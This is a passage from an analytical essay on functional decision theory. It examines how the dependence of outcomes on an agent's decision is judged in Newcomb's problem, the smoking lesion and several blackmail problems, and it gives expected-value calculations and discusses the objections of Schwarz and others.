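It is also unclear what counts as a twin. Suppose the predictor knows only that the agent follows FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a predictor who can follow Fiona's reasoning will have no trouble predicting that she one-boxes. Such a predictor has worked out what her decision function returns, so Yudkowsky and Soares draw the arrow. Another predictor has only noticed that people who follow FDT tend to take one box. *Pragmatic FDT* considers a predictor who reads which algorithm the agent runs but not what she decides, and recommends two-boxing. Both predictors start from the same fact about Fiona and make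 the same prediction. Whether she should take one box or two depends on how the predictor got from that fact to the prediction, which she may have no way of finding out.

### How sure does the agent have to be?

If she can't find out, she can try to take her uncertainty into account. Let *s* be her credence that the arrow belongs in the graph. She can then weight the two columns of the table at the start of this section by *s* and 1 − *s* (the calculation is the present author's own):

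- One-boxing is worth *s* × $990,000 + (1 − *s*) × *p* × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing is worth *s* × $11,000 + (1 − *s*) × (*p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000).

When we subtract, the terms containing *p* cancel. One-boxing is ahead by *s* × $979,000 − (1 − *s*) × $1,000, or *s* × $980,000 − $1,000. So one-boxing wins when *s* exceeds 1,000/980,000, or about 0.001.

An agent who is 99.8% sure that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision should therefore still take one box. In the standard problem, a supporter of one-boxing only needs to make this dependence slightly credible.

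The threshold is so low because a million dollars is much more than a thousand. In Bentham's Bulldog's version of the problem, the opaque box may contain $2,000 and the other box holds $1,000. With the arrow and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $1,980 and two-boxing $1,020. Without the arrow, two-boxing is still $1,000 better. One-boxing therefore wins only if *s* exceeds about 0.51, which means the agent must think the arrow more likely than not to belong.

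The low threshold also makes two-boxing against the gene predictor hard to justify when a million dollars is at stake, because the agent has to be about 99.9% sure that the prediction doesn't depend on her decision. *Pragmatic FDT* includes a calculation much like the one above, in which the agent weights each option by the probability that the link is real, but still recommends two-boxing against the gene. This is because the agent considers only links that are likely to be real, and nobody has a way to build or confirm one between a decision and a gene. If she considered unlikely links too, a 1 in 500 chance of this one would be enough to make her take one box.

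These calculations make sense if *s* measures how little the agent knows about the predictor. The predictor may be running a simulation or checking a gene, and she can look for evidence of which. *Pragmatic FDT* recommends randomised trials, which could expose a predictor who relies on a superficial correlation. Her credence would rise or fall with the results.

An agent might know exactly how the predictor works and still not know whether to draw an arrow from her decision function to the prediction. Suppose the predictor uses a rough model of her that usually gives the same answer she does, and her decision function returns one-boxing. If it had returned two-boxing, would the model have done so too? Bentham's Bulldog maintains that there is no fact of the matter, and that FDT gives no advice unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. Soares and Fallenstein worried in 2015 that such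 questions might be meaningless.

If there is no fact, *s* isn't a credence about anything, and no evidence could favor 0.002 over 0.0005. Yet the agent takes one box if *s* is 0.002 and both boxes if *s* is 0.0005.

She could try to allow for this by letting *s* be her credence that there is a fact and that it favours the arrow. But then she needs a value for each act in the case where there is no fact. If she uses CDT's values, the threshold for one-boxing is the same as before. Equation (4), however, gives no values for this case, because it needs a correct graph and there isn't one. *Pragmatic FDT* makes CDT the default here, but that is a choice about how to extend FDT and doesn't follow from it.

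## Why is the smoking lesion said not to depend on the agent's decision?

In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, they leave out the kind of arrow that they draw in Newcomb's problem. An agent is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is harmless in her imaginary world, but it correlates with a fatal lung cancer because an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of its carriers the cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. The agent can't find out whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares set the value of smoking at $1,000 and the value of not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

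A CDT agent smokes, because smoking can't give her cancer. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent smokes.

Philosophers use cases like this because people disagree so much about Newcomb's problem. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems* mentions that some have argued that intuitions are clearer in "medical Newcomb problems", which are also more realistic. Most people think it would be silly to refrain from smoking. Defenders of CDT then argue that one-boxing is silly for the same reason, since taking one box can't fill box B, just as refraining can't remove a lesion. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and smoke. If FDT recommends both, its defenders have to explain how the two cases differ.

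### Changing the labels

Gibbard and Harper noticed that changing the labels turns a model of Newcomb's problem into a model of the smoking lesion. "Predisposed to two-box" becomes "has the lesion", "predicted to two-box" becomes "gets cancer", "box B is empty" becomes "dead", and "takes both boxes" becomes "smokes". A few labels fit badly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, "accurate" becomes "unlucky", so someone without the lesion who escapes cancer counts as unlucky. But the probabilities and payoffs stay the same.

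The EDT agent's figures therefore apply here too. Refraining is worth $990,000 to her and smoking $11,000. Because the lesion raises the risk of cancer by 98 percentage points, she would refrain even if the correlation were much weaker, as long as smokers were at least about 0.1 percentage points more likely than non-smokers to have the lesion.

The CDT agent can use the same graph here too, with the lesion in place of the predisposition. One arrow runs from the lesion to the act and another from the lesion to the cancer. When she intervenes on her act, she erases the first arrow and leaves the risk of cancer unchanged, so smoking is worth $1,000 more than not smoking.

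Yudkowsky and Soares say that in the smoking lesion, the decision function of Fiona, their FDT agent, should have an arrow to her act but none to cancer, because whether the cancer spreads "does not depend upon the output of the FDT procedure". The verdict depends on this claim. If Fiona kept her graph from Newcomb's problem and changed only the labels, setting her function to "refrain" would lower the risk of cancer to 1%, and setting it to "smoke" would raise it to 99%. These are the EDT agent's figures, so she would refrain.

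The payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem, so the threshold calculated in the previous section applies here too. If Fiona thinks there is more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the arrow from her decision function to cancer belongs in the graph, she should refrain from smoking. The low threshold supported one-boxing, but here it counts against smoking, because she should smoke only if she is almost certain that the arrow doesn't belong.

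### Why leave the arrow out?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's predictor reasons about the agent's behavior, whereas cancer appears without any evaluation of her future decisions. They therefore call the correlation between smoking and cancer merely statistical. They add that a CDT agent would gladly commit in advance to taking one box but not to refraining from smoking.

This judgment is easier to accept than the one in Newcomb's problem, because the story describes the whole route from lesion to cancer, and nothing along it resembles the agent's reasoning. Still, the reason for leaving out the arrow is an intuition about a clear case. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "we would not say" the agent's choice makes any relevant difference to whether a lesion produces cancer. When they introduce subjunctive dependence, they describe the contrast between "predictor-like things" and "lesion-like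 things" as the basic intuition behind FDT. Since they use the contrast to explain dependence, they can't use their account of dependence to justify the contrast.

Yudkowsky (2016) offers a better argument in *Toxoplasmosis dilemma*, which replaces the lesion with a cat parasite. Suppose that infection makes people like cats more. In an experiment, 20% of the people who chose to pet a kitten turned out to be infected, against 10% of those who refrained. Petting this kitten can't infect anyone. It gives 1,000 units of pleasure, and being infected takes away 10,000,000. For an EDT agent, petting the kitten raises the probability that she is infected by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 1,000,000 units, so she refrains.

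Yudkowsky considers what would happen if agents who follow logical decision theories, the family that includes FDT, all refrained. An observer could not then tell from their refraining which of them were infected, and they would be infected at the same rate as everyone else in the experiment. So an agent who imagines her function returning "refrain" has no reason to imagine herself healthier. This argument assumes that the infection rate among such agents is the same whatever their function returns. That is reasonable to believe about a parasite, but it is again the judgment that no arrow belongs between the function's output and infection.

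Elsewhere in the same entry, Yudkowsky reasons in the other direction, from verdict to structure. He says that since logical decision theories treat the kitten and the boxes differently, they must assign the two problems different structures. An agent using equation (4) can't argue this way, because she needs the structure before she can get a verdict.

The distinction also applies to the gene predictor from the previous section, who fills box B for anyone without a two-boxing gene. Like the lesion, the gene influences both the choice and the outcome. If Fiona smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on her decision function, she should also take both boxes against the gene predictor. Some people find smoking obviously right but feel drawn to one box when the gene determines who gets the money. They can't defend both responses by appealing to dependence unless they find another difference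 between the cases.

### Two sets of preferences

After removing the arrow to cancer from Fiona's graph, the modeller must still decide how the lesion affects her decision-making, which the original story leaves vague. The lesion has to influence her action, and her action is whatever her decision function returns.

Yudkowsky and Soares decide that the lesion works through Fiona's preferences. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and −$1 if she doesn't. An agent's goals help to determine which function she computes, so Fiona might be running either of two functions, one for each set of preferences, and she can't tell which. The graph has a node for each function, and the lesion determines which one her act follows. Neither node has an arrow to the lesion or to cancer.

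Suppose that she does have the lesion, so that she is setting the output of the first function. Let *p* now be the probability she gives to having the lesion, and let *q* be the probability she gives to the second function returning "smoke". Her two hypotheticals are worth:

- smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

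The first term in each line covers the case in which she has the lesion. She then has a 1% chance of surviving, worth $10,000, and gets another $1,000 if she smokes. The second term covers the case in which she doesn't have the lesion. She then has a 99% chance of surviving, and the second function controls her act, so nothing she does to the first function makes a difference. The second terms are identical and cancel, so smoking is worth *p* × $1,000 more than not smoking.

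If *p* is 20% and *q* is zero, smoking is worth $794,200 and refraining $794,000. Smoking is worth $200 more only because *p* is the same in both hypotheticals, and that holds only because the graph has no arrow from the function to the lesion. If refraining lowered *p* to 19%, refraining would be worth $803,800 and Fiona would refrain.

The construction has one merit: the correlation in the story would hold among FDT agents without any arrow from their decisions to the lesion. A Fiona without the lesion slightly dislikes smoking and refrains, so *q* should be zero, as Yudkowsky and Soares note. In a population of Fionas, everyone with the lesion would therefore smoke and nobody else would.

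It is harder to see how Fiona could be ignorant of her own preferences. She has to calculate that smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, and she could get that answer only if she liked smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares say that her preferences are a black box to her, and that she uses them without knowing what they are. But in equation (4) an agent picks out the variable to set by naming the function's inputs, and here the two functions differ only in what she values. *Toxoplasmosis dilemma* raises the same difficulty. FDT's definition refers to the agent's own algorithm, including her utility function, so Yudkowsky concludes that an ideal FDT agent should already know what she values. He adds that nobody has yet formalized uncertain self-knowledge in this family of theories.

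If Fiona did know her preferences, she would still smoke. She would know that she had the lesion, so *p* would be 1 and smoking would be better by the full $1,000. But an EDT agent who knew her own preferences would smoke too, because she would already have inferred the lesion from her craving and smoking would give her no further evidence of it. Agents following any of the three theories would then smoke, so the problem would no longer distinguish FDT from EDT.

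### A lesion that changes how the agent reasons

The lesion could also affect people's decision procedure. In a comment on *Smoking lesion*, an online reference entry on the problem, a reader asks whether the gene might cause its carriers to believe in FDT.

Suppose the lesion makes its carriers follow FDT, and everyone else follows EDT. The carriers smoke and the others refrain, so the correlation in the story holds. An FDT agent who knows which theory she follows can work out that she has the lesion. Her risk of cancer is 99% whichever output she imagines for her decision function, so she expects $11,000 from smoking and $10,000 from refraining, and she smokes. EDT agents in this world average $990,000, but refraining wouldn't get her their results, because she would still have the lesion.

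This answer relies on the agent treating her own decision theory as fixed. Schwarz observes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares assume an FDT agent is certain that she follows FDT and keeps this certainty in every hypothetical. He says they give no reason for this assumption, and he asks why she couldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a particular choice, which at least isn't mathematically impossible.

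Schwarz doesn't apply his suggestion to the smoking lesion, but it matters there. In a world where only EDT agents refrain, an agent who imagines being the kind of person who refrains might imagine herself following EDT and therefore free of the lesion. Refraining would then look better by $979,000. She could also imagine following a different theory but having the same lesion, in which case she would smoke. Schwarz's supposition doesn't by itself determine which of these she should imagine.

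If the lesion instead replaces FDT with some other procedure, an agent who knows she follows FDT also knows she doesn't have the lesion. Smoking is worth $991,000 to her and refraining $990,000, so she smokes in this case too. But she is then a smoker without the lesion, so the correlation in the story can't hold for agents like her.

In a more difficult version, the lesion affects the agent's reasoning by making arguments for smoking seem more convincing. The modeller could reuse the switch, with one function for people whose reasoning the lesion has altered and another for everyone else. If neither function has an arrow to the lesion, smoking is still better for an agent who values it. Alternatively, the modeller could replace the lesion with the decision function as the common cause of the act and the cancer, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with the predisposition in Newcomb's problem, and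 then the agent refrains from smoking.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's objections to CDT could seem to favor the second graph. They say that a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same, which they compare to imagining a working calculator that gets 6288 + 1048 wrong. An FDT agent who uses the switch imagines something similar. She imagines a carrier of the lesion who concludes that she should not smoke, although in the story the lesion leads its carriers to conclude that they should.

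FDT's defenders can reasonably reply that every intervention breaks some connection, and that Yudkowsky and Soares want an FDT agent's hypotheticals to respect logical constraints as well as causal ones. The lesion physically determines which function a person's brain computes, but it doesn't compute that function itself, so a different output wouldn't require a different artery. This reply works as long as the lesion only influences the reasoning. It is less clear that it would work if the tissue that caused the cancer also carried out part of the reasoning, because the modeller would then have to decide whether the cancer depended on the tissue or on the conclusion it helped produce.

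In some cases with the same statistics, an FDT agent should treat the harm as dependent on her decision. In one such case, a poisoner studies a record of people who faced this choice with the same information, finds the gene most common among the smokers, and poisons everybody who carries it. Many people in the record follow FDT, and they share a gene that is rare in everyone else. If their decision function returns "smoke", the poisoner finds their gene and poisons everyone who has it, including the agent. If it returns "refrain", he picks a different gene. The agent can't cause any change in the record, but the FDT agents in it computed the same function that she is computing now. Her graph should therefore have an arrow from that function to the record and another from the record to the poisoning, and she should refrain.

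The presence of an algorithm isn't enough to justify an arrow, though. Bentham's Bulldog describes a version in which an algorithm checks whether someone has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. This algorithm examines an artery and computes nothing like her decision function, so on Yudkowsky and Soares's approach she should still smoke. Bentham's Bulldog uses the case to argue against a rule under which she would consider whatever her choice led her to expect other algorithms to do, because she would then refrain from smoking.

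### "Badly confused"

The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1984 that the smoking lesion problem is quite contrived when fully formalized, because the agents must choose without knowing their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that the problem is even more unfair to EDT than people generally suppose.

Their reason is that the EDT agent's beliefs are false. If she lives among other EDT agents, none of them smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Smoking and the lesion are therefore uncorrelated, but her model includes a correlation. The model would be accurate only if she lived among people who decide in some other way, didn't know this, and didn't know her own desires. This breaks Yudkowsky and Soares's rule that, in their comparisons, each agent's model should accurately portray her situation.

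EDT's defenders also have a reply that accepts the problem's setup, called the tickle defense. The agent feels a craving for a cigarette (the "tickle") before she decides. The craving is the evidence of the lesion, and once she has taken it into account, choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an EDT agent who reasons this way smokes, but they point out that she also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. They conclude that the smoking lesion is "badly confused", say they include it only for its historical significance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

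The concession doesn't fit easily with the rest of their paper. Their abstract lists the smoking lesion among the problems in which FDT agents get more utility than EDT agents. They also use it to answer the charge that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people. That charge is plausible against EDT, they say, because EDT's poor performance in the smoking lesion independently shows that it is irrational. If the problem abuses EDT, that performance is very weak evidence of irrationality.

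### One equation, four combinations

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "a single compact decision criterion", equation (4), prescribes both one-boxing and smoking. The equation is the same in both problems, but an agent can reach any combination of choices with it, depending on whether her decision function has an arrow to the prediction and whether it has one to the cancer.

| Arrow to the prediction | Arrow to the cancer | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
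|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | One box | Smoke |
| Yes | Yes | One box | Refrain |
| No | No | Two boxes | Smoke |
| No | Yes | Two boxes | Refrain |

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the first row. The second matches EDT's choices and the third matches CDT's. Gibbard and Harper thought a consistent agent had to be in the second or third row. Equation (4) answers them by showing that an agent can be in the first without contradicting herself, but it doesn't show that she should be there, because it treats all four rows alike.

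FDT's authors need a problem in which their theory and EDT give different advice. Newcomb's problem can't serve, because the two theories agree about it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point this out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, although they think that EDT is flawed and that the philosopher David Lewis was right to accuse it of managing the news.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest replacements for the smoking lesion problem, including one in which an agent may take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that a ray had hit her, and she would expect to lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, which confirms her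 belief about herself.

An FDT agent sets her decision function to "take $100" and leaves the chance of a cosmic ray unchanged, so she takes the $100. The agent in this problem knows her own desires, and noticing a craving wouldn't help her if she followed EDT. The FDT agent still has to judge that the ray doesn't depend on her decision function, but hardly anyone would dispute that. The cosmic ray problem supports the claim that FDT agents can ignore some correlations that mislead EDT agents. It doesn't help with a gene that shapes someone's reasoning, because people do disagree about dependence in that case.

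## What is assumed to depend on the agent in the blackmail cases?

XOR blackmail is another problem that Yudkowsky and Soares offer in place of the smoking lesion. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, but she doesn't know whether it is true. A greedy but strictly honest predictor, who never makes a mistake, finds out whether it is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for the money and states that either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) The predictor sends the letter only if this statement is true.

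Let *t* be the probability that she has termites. There are four possibilities:

| | Termites (probability *t*) | No termites (probability 1 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

An EDT agent who has received the letter considers only the two cases in which the letter is sent. She loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. The tickle defense doesn't help her, because the predictor's rule, not a craving, links her payment to the termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even if she knows herself perfectly. A predictor who knows this can collect $1,000 from every EDT agent whose house is free of termites.

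An FDT agent compares whole rows. If her decision function returns "pay", her expected loss is *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000. If it returns "refuse", her expected loss is *t* × $1,000,000. With *t* at 10%, that is $100,900 against $100,000, so she refuses. Paying would change which houses receive the letters, but not which have termites.

The difference can be much larger. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an artificial agent that trades shares sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million. An agent that pays expects to lose $100.2 million, and one that refuses expects to lose $600,000.

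A CDT agent also refuses, but she treats both the letter and the termites as fixed, so paying leaves her $1,000 worse off. The journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives nearly the same calculation for the FDT agent. It subtracts $1,000 for paying whether or not she has termites, so her total loss if she has them is $1,001,000. This is a mistake, because an agent who would pay never gets the letter if she has termites, but it doesn't affect the verdict.

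### The termites or the letter?

In the FDT agent's graph, arrows run from her decision function to the prediction, from the prediction to the letter, and from the termites to both the letter and her losses. No arrow runs from her function to the termites, and the verdict against paying depends on this omission. The arrow to the prediction decides Newcomb's problem but makes no difference to the verdict here, because without it she would still lose money by paying and gain nothing.

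In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent. The correspondent suspected that XOR blackmail contradicts itself. If the predictor is always right and the letter has arrived, an agent who pays must not have termites, so she seems able to change whether she has termites by choosing whether to pay. The correspondent concluded that the best strategy before any letter comes is never to pay, but that once it has come, it is best to pay.

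Soares replied that the case doesn't need a perfect predictor and could probably work with one who is right 51% of the time, if termites cost enough compared with the payment. This is true for the figures in this problem. If *t* is 50% and the predictor is right 51% of the time, an EDT agent holding the letter thinks termites are 49% likely if she pays and 51% likely if she refuses. The difference is worth $20,000 to her, so she still pays.

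On the main point, he wrote, "Clearly, you don't have control over the probability of termites". The agent controls only whether the letter comes, so she must decide whether to spend $1,000 to make it come when she has no termites rather than when she does. *Cheating Death in Damascus* is equally brief, stating that in all its problems "it's clear what the dependency hypotheses should be".

Soares's answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the predictor's accuracy. Suppose that the agent has the letter, has termites and is going to refuse. If she imagines paying instead, these facts no longer fit the predictor's rule, and she has three ways to deal with the conflict:

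- She can keep the letter and the termites and imagine that the predictor made a mistake, as a CDT agent does.
- She can keep the termites and imagine that the letter never came, as an FDT agent does.
- She can keep the letter and imagine that there are no termites, as Soares's correspondent did.

The second and third both respect the rule that the predictor is always right, so that rule can't be the reason for preferring one to the other. The reason is causal. The termites got into the house regardless of any prediction, whereas the predictor decided whether to send the letter based on what she would do. We can check this by comparing people who receive letters with the whole population. Among recipients, everyone who refuses has termites and nobody who pays does. In the whole population, those who would pay should have termites as often as those who would refuse.

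Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *Termite dilemma*, adds "I didn't put it there" to the letter, which makes the judgment easier. If the predictor had infested the house of everyone likely to refuse, the termites would depend on the agent's decision function, and an FDT agent would pay. He also objects to the name "XOR blackmail", because nobody is threatening to do anything and a predictor who writes to people who refuse is giving them a free warning about their termites.

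The judgment that the termites don't depend on the agent's output is well supported, but she has to be nearly certain of it to refuse to pay. By the present author's calculation, paying would be $999,000 better if the termites changed with her output while the letter stayed fixed, and at most $1,000 worse if they didn't. So a credence of about 1 in 1,000 in that dependence would be enough to make her pay.

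### A threat that depends on the answer

The analysis of mechanical blackmail has to include a dependence on the agent's decision, while the analysis of XOR blackmail has to leave the corresponding dependence out. In mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would ruin both him and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, he can't stop it himself. He predicts her perfectly and starts it only if he expects her to pay. She then receives a message that the program is running.

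EDT and CDT agents both pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Both would have welcomed a chance to commit in advance to refusing, because the blackmailer would then have left them alone.

An FDT agent's graph has an arrow from her function's output on the input "threat received" to the blackmailer's prediction, and another from the prediction to the threat. If she sets the output to "pay", the threat comes and she loses $1,000. If she sets it to "refuse", no threat comes and she loses nothing, so she refuses. Without the first arrow, the threat would have the same probability *c* in both hypotheticals. Paying would cost *c* × $1,000 and refusing would cost *c* × $1,000,000, so she would pay.

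Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes. If there is a 0.09% chance that he wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. Paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses. They then say that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. But refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so she should still refuse. She should pay only if the chance is above 0.1%. They probably meant 0.11%, which makes the average cost of refusing $1,100.

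These figures are for a blackmailer who threatens everyone who would pay. More generally, with these sums, refusing is better only if people who would pay are threatened more than 1,000 times as often as people who would refuse. If the blackmailer threatened only a tenth of those who would pay, paying would cost $100 on average, so the agent should pay even at an error rate of 0.09%.

Soares and Fallenstein agree that choosing a policy in advance is enough to justify refusing in their original version of this case, without any new kind of dependence, because a form of CDT that selects policies refuses to pay. They devised "retro blackmail" to show that choosing a policy in advance isn't always enough. In retro blackmail, a researcher obtains a copy of an artificial agent's original source code. The agent then has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay, before the researcher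 decides whether to make the threat.

Rewriting the agent now can't causally affect the old copy. An agent that counts only causal effects therefore sees no benefit in being rewritten, and it pays when the threat comes. Depending on how someone draws its causal graph, it might even spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten, because it expects the threat anyway and refusing would cost $50 million more than paying. Soares and Fallenstein want an agent to reason that the old code describes something that will face the same choice and make it the same way. This requires an arrow from the agent's present decision to a prediction based on an old copy, the kind of arrow FDT uses in Newcomb's problem.

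### Blackmailers who threaten everyone

Some blackmailers may not predict anything. The following calculation is the present author's. Suppose each agent meets one blackmailer. A fraction *r* of blackmailers threaten everyone they meet, and the rest predict perfectly and threaten only people who would pay. All ask for $1,000, and the agent can't tell which kind she has met.

If the agent would pay, she always receives a threat and loses $1,000. If she would refuse, only the indiscriminate blackmailers threaten her, and she expects to lose *r* × $1,000,000. So an FDT agent refuses when *r* is below 0.1% and pays when it is above. At 0.2%, for example, refusing costs $2,000 on average.

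The same calculation applies if she is unsure whether to draw the arrow. She should refuse to pay only if she is more than 99.9% sure that the threat depends on what her function returns. In Newcomb's problem, a credence of about 0.1% in the dependence is enough for one-boxing. The thresholds differ because one-boxing wins a million dollars if the dependence is real, while refusing loses a million if it isn't.

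The size of the demand also matters. If the blackmailers asked for $900,000, she should refuse unless *r* was above 90%. With *r* at 0.05%, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1,000 but would pay anything under $500. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly could therefore get $499 from her, provided that the indiscriminate ones asked for the same amount. A few indiscriminate blackmailers would be enough to make FDT agents pay small demands, although Yudkowsky and Soares say that these agents resist extortion.

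A further difficulty arises when *r* is 0.05% and the demand is $1,000. An FDT agent who knows that she refuses such demands can infer that any threat she receives comes from an indiscriminate blackmailer, since the others never threaten people like her. If he had told her that he threatens everyone, she would have treated the threat as independent of her decision and paid. But if she only infers this from her own refusal, FDT still requires her to refuse, because she doesn't use her observation to revise her probabilities. The requirement has a justification, since if she paid because of her inference, the other blackmailers would predict that and threaten her too, and the inference would no longer be sound.

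### Who is responding to whom?

In mechanical blackmail, Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay. His rule is therefore fixed before the agent starts to calculate, and whether he threatens her depends on whether he expects her to pay.

*The Blackmail Equation*, an online account of a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, describes a blackmailer who needs to calculate less. He credibly commits to revealing a countess's affair unless she pays him, and she generally does. If he would have made this commitment whatever she was going to do, the modeller has no reason to draw an arrow from her decision function to the threat, and an FDT agent in her place would pay.

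But he may have committed himself only because he predicted that she would give in. In that case his commitment depends on her policy. Her policy may also depend on a prediction about him, if she gives in only to people who she thinks will carry out their threats. Each is then reasoning about the other, and it is no longer obvious whose choice should be treated as depending on whose.

With the payoffs of mechanical blackmail, two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither party can do better by changing only their own policy. In the first, the blackmailer threatens and the agent pays, because she would lose $1,000,000 if she refused. In the second, the agent's policy is to refuse and the blackmailer makes no threat, because he would lose $1,000,000 if he threatened her anyway. The agent can secure the second outcome by refusing if the blackmailer responds to her policy, and the blackmailer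 can secure the first by threatening if she responds to his.

Interventions make this worse, because an agent who sets her own function's output removes any arrow from the blackmailer's reasoning to that output, and so imagines him responding to her. If he follows FDT too, he sets his own function's output and imagines her responding to him. She then concludes that she should refuse, he concludes that he should threaten, and if both act on this, both lose $1,000,000. Each person's graph would be reasonable if the other were only a predictor, but the two graphs can't both be accurate.

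*The Commitment Races problem* points out that which agent responds to the other's commitment depends on what each has learned about the other in the course of her own thinking, not on who committed first by the clock. An agent who looks only at consequences gives in to whatever commitments she has learned about by the time she chooses, so each agent has a reason to commit herself before she has thought very much about the other. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggests that agents who keep to policies chosen in advance may do worse on average in complicated environments, partly because they fail to coordinate. It also reports Yudkowsky's more hopeful view that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to avoid commitment races.

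Soares acknowledged in the 2017 exchange that agents who model each other can get caught in loops. He cited work on "reflective oracles", idealized devices that answer probabilistic questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Agents with such an oracle can always reach stable beliefs about one another. But MIRI explains that this work uses CDT, partly because nobody has a general algorithm for the hypotheticals that FDT needs. Stable beliefs also wouldn't settle the blackmail case, because both outcomes are stable.

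The modeller must also decide what the blackmailer would have done if he hadn't made the threat. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* defines blackmail by comparison with a default in which the other person leaves the victim alone. Both of the victim's options are worse for her than this default. In ordinary trade, the options on offer are better for her than the default. A policy of refusing therefore helps her against a blackmailer but leaves her worse off with a merchant. Once someone has made the threat or the offer, the default hasn't happened, and the payoffs of the remaining options don't show what it was. An FDT agent needs the default in her graph because it determines what she imagines when she imagines refusing.

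### The threat has already arrived

Suppose everyone agrees about the arrows. The blackmailer is an extremely good predictor, and he would almost certainly have left the agent alone if she were going to refuse. He has threatened her anyway. She can avoid ruin by paying him $1, and she is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He considers it irrelevant that she probably wouldn't have received the threat if she were the kind of person who refuses, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

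A better theory of dependence wouldn't answer this objection, because Schwarz can accept that the threat depended on the agent's decision function and still deny that this dependence matters to her now. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the consequence that he finds absurd. They say that when the blackmailer makes mistakes 0.09% of the time, the FDT agent refuses even after she has received the letter, and "even though she knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly".

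Schwarz also points out that FDT evaluates refusing by looking at situations in which the agent doesn't refuse. This follows from the graph. When she sets her function's output to "refuse", she imagines a 99.91% chance that no threat comes and there is nothing to refuse. The whole advantage of refusing comes from those cases. In the remaining 0.09%, she does refuse, and she is $999,000 worse off than if she had paid.

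This is a problem for the formula that FDT is supposed to share with CDT and EDT, which values an act by what would follow if the agent did it after observing *x*. In the hypothetical used to evaluate refusing, she usually neither observes the threat nor refuses. Schwarz therefore recommends that FDT's defenders stop saying that the agent considers what would happen if she acted differently, and say instead that she supposes FDT has a different output. He also doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected utility maximization from more basic conditions on preference, applies to FDT. He doubts it partly because supposing that FDT recommends an act can make it false that the agent performs it.

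Several readers have defended FDT in the comments on Schwarz's essay. One argued that it is logically impossible for an FDT agent to refuse an infallible blackmailer and suffer for it, and rare for this to happen with a fallible one. Schwarz replied that he had fallible blackmailers in mind, so his cases are possible. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks it is fairer to test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, however they came about, though he admits he can't prove this to someone who prefers to compare population averages.

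Another defender, quoted by a reader, suggested that the person receiving the threat might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, and probably does if she refuses. Soares and Fallenstein wrote similarly in 2015 that the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really observing the threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. The suggestion is hard to accept as a literal claim about what the agent should believe, because refusing doesn't make her disappear. It works better as a description of the policy that FDT recommends, but then it gives no separate reason to follow that policy.

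*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a more promising defense. Everyone agrees that an agent who could bind herself in advance to refuse should do so, so she might commit to acting, in every such case, as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. Schwarz could accept this for someone who had made the commitment, but he disagrees about someone who hasn't. He also points out that a vengeful CDT agent, who would rather ruin the blackmailer than pay him, refuses too and is just as safe. But such an agent has different preferences, and FDT is meant to advise people who don't care about revenge.

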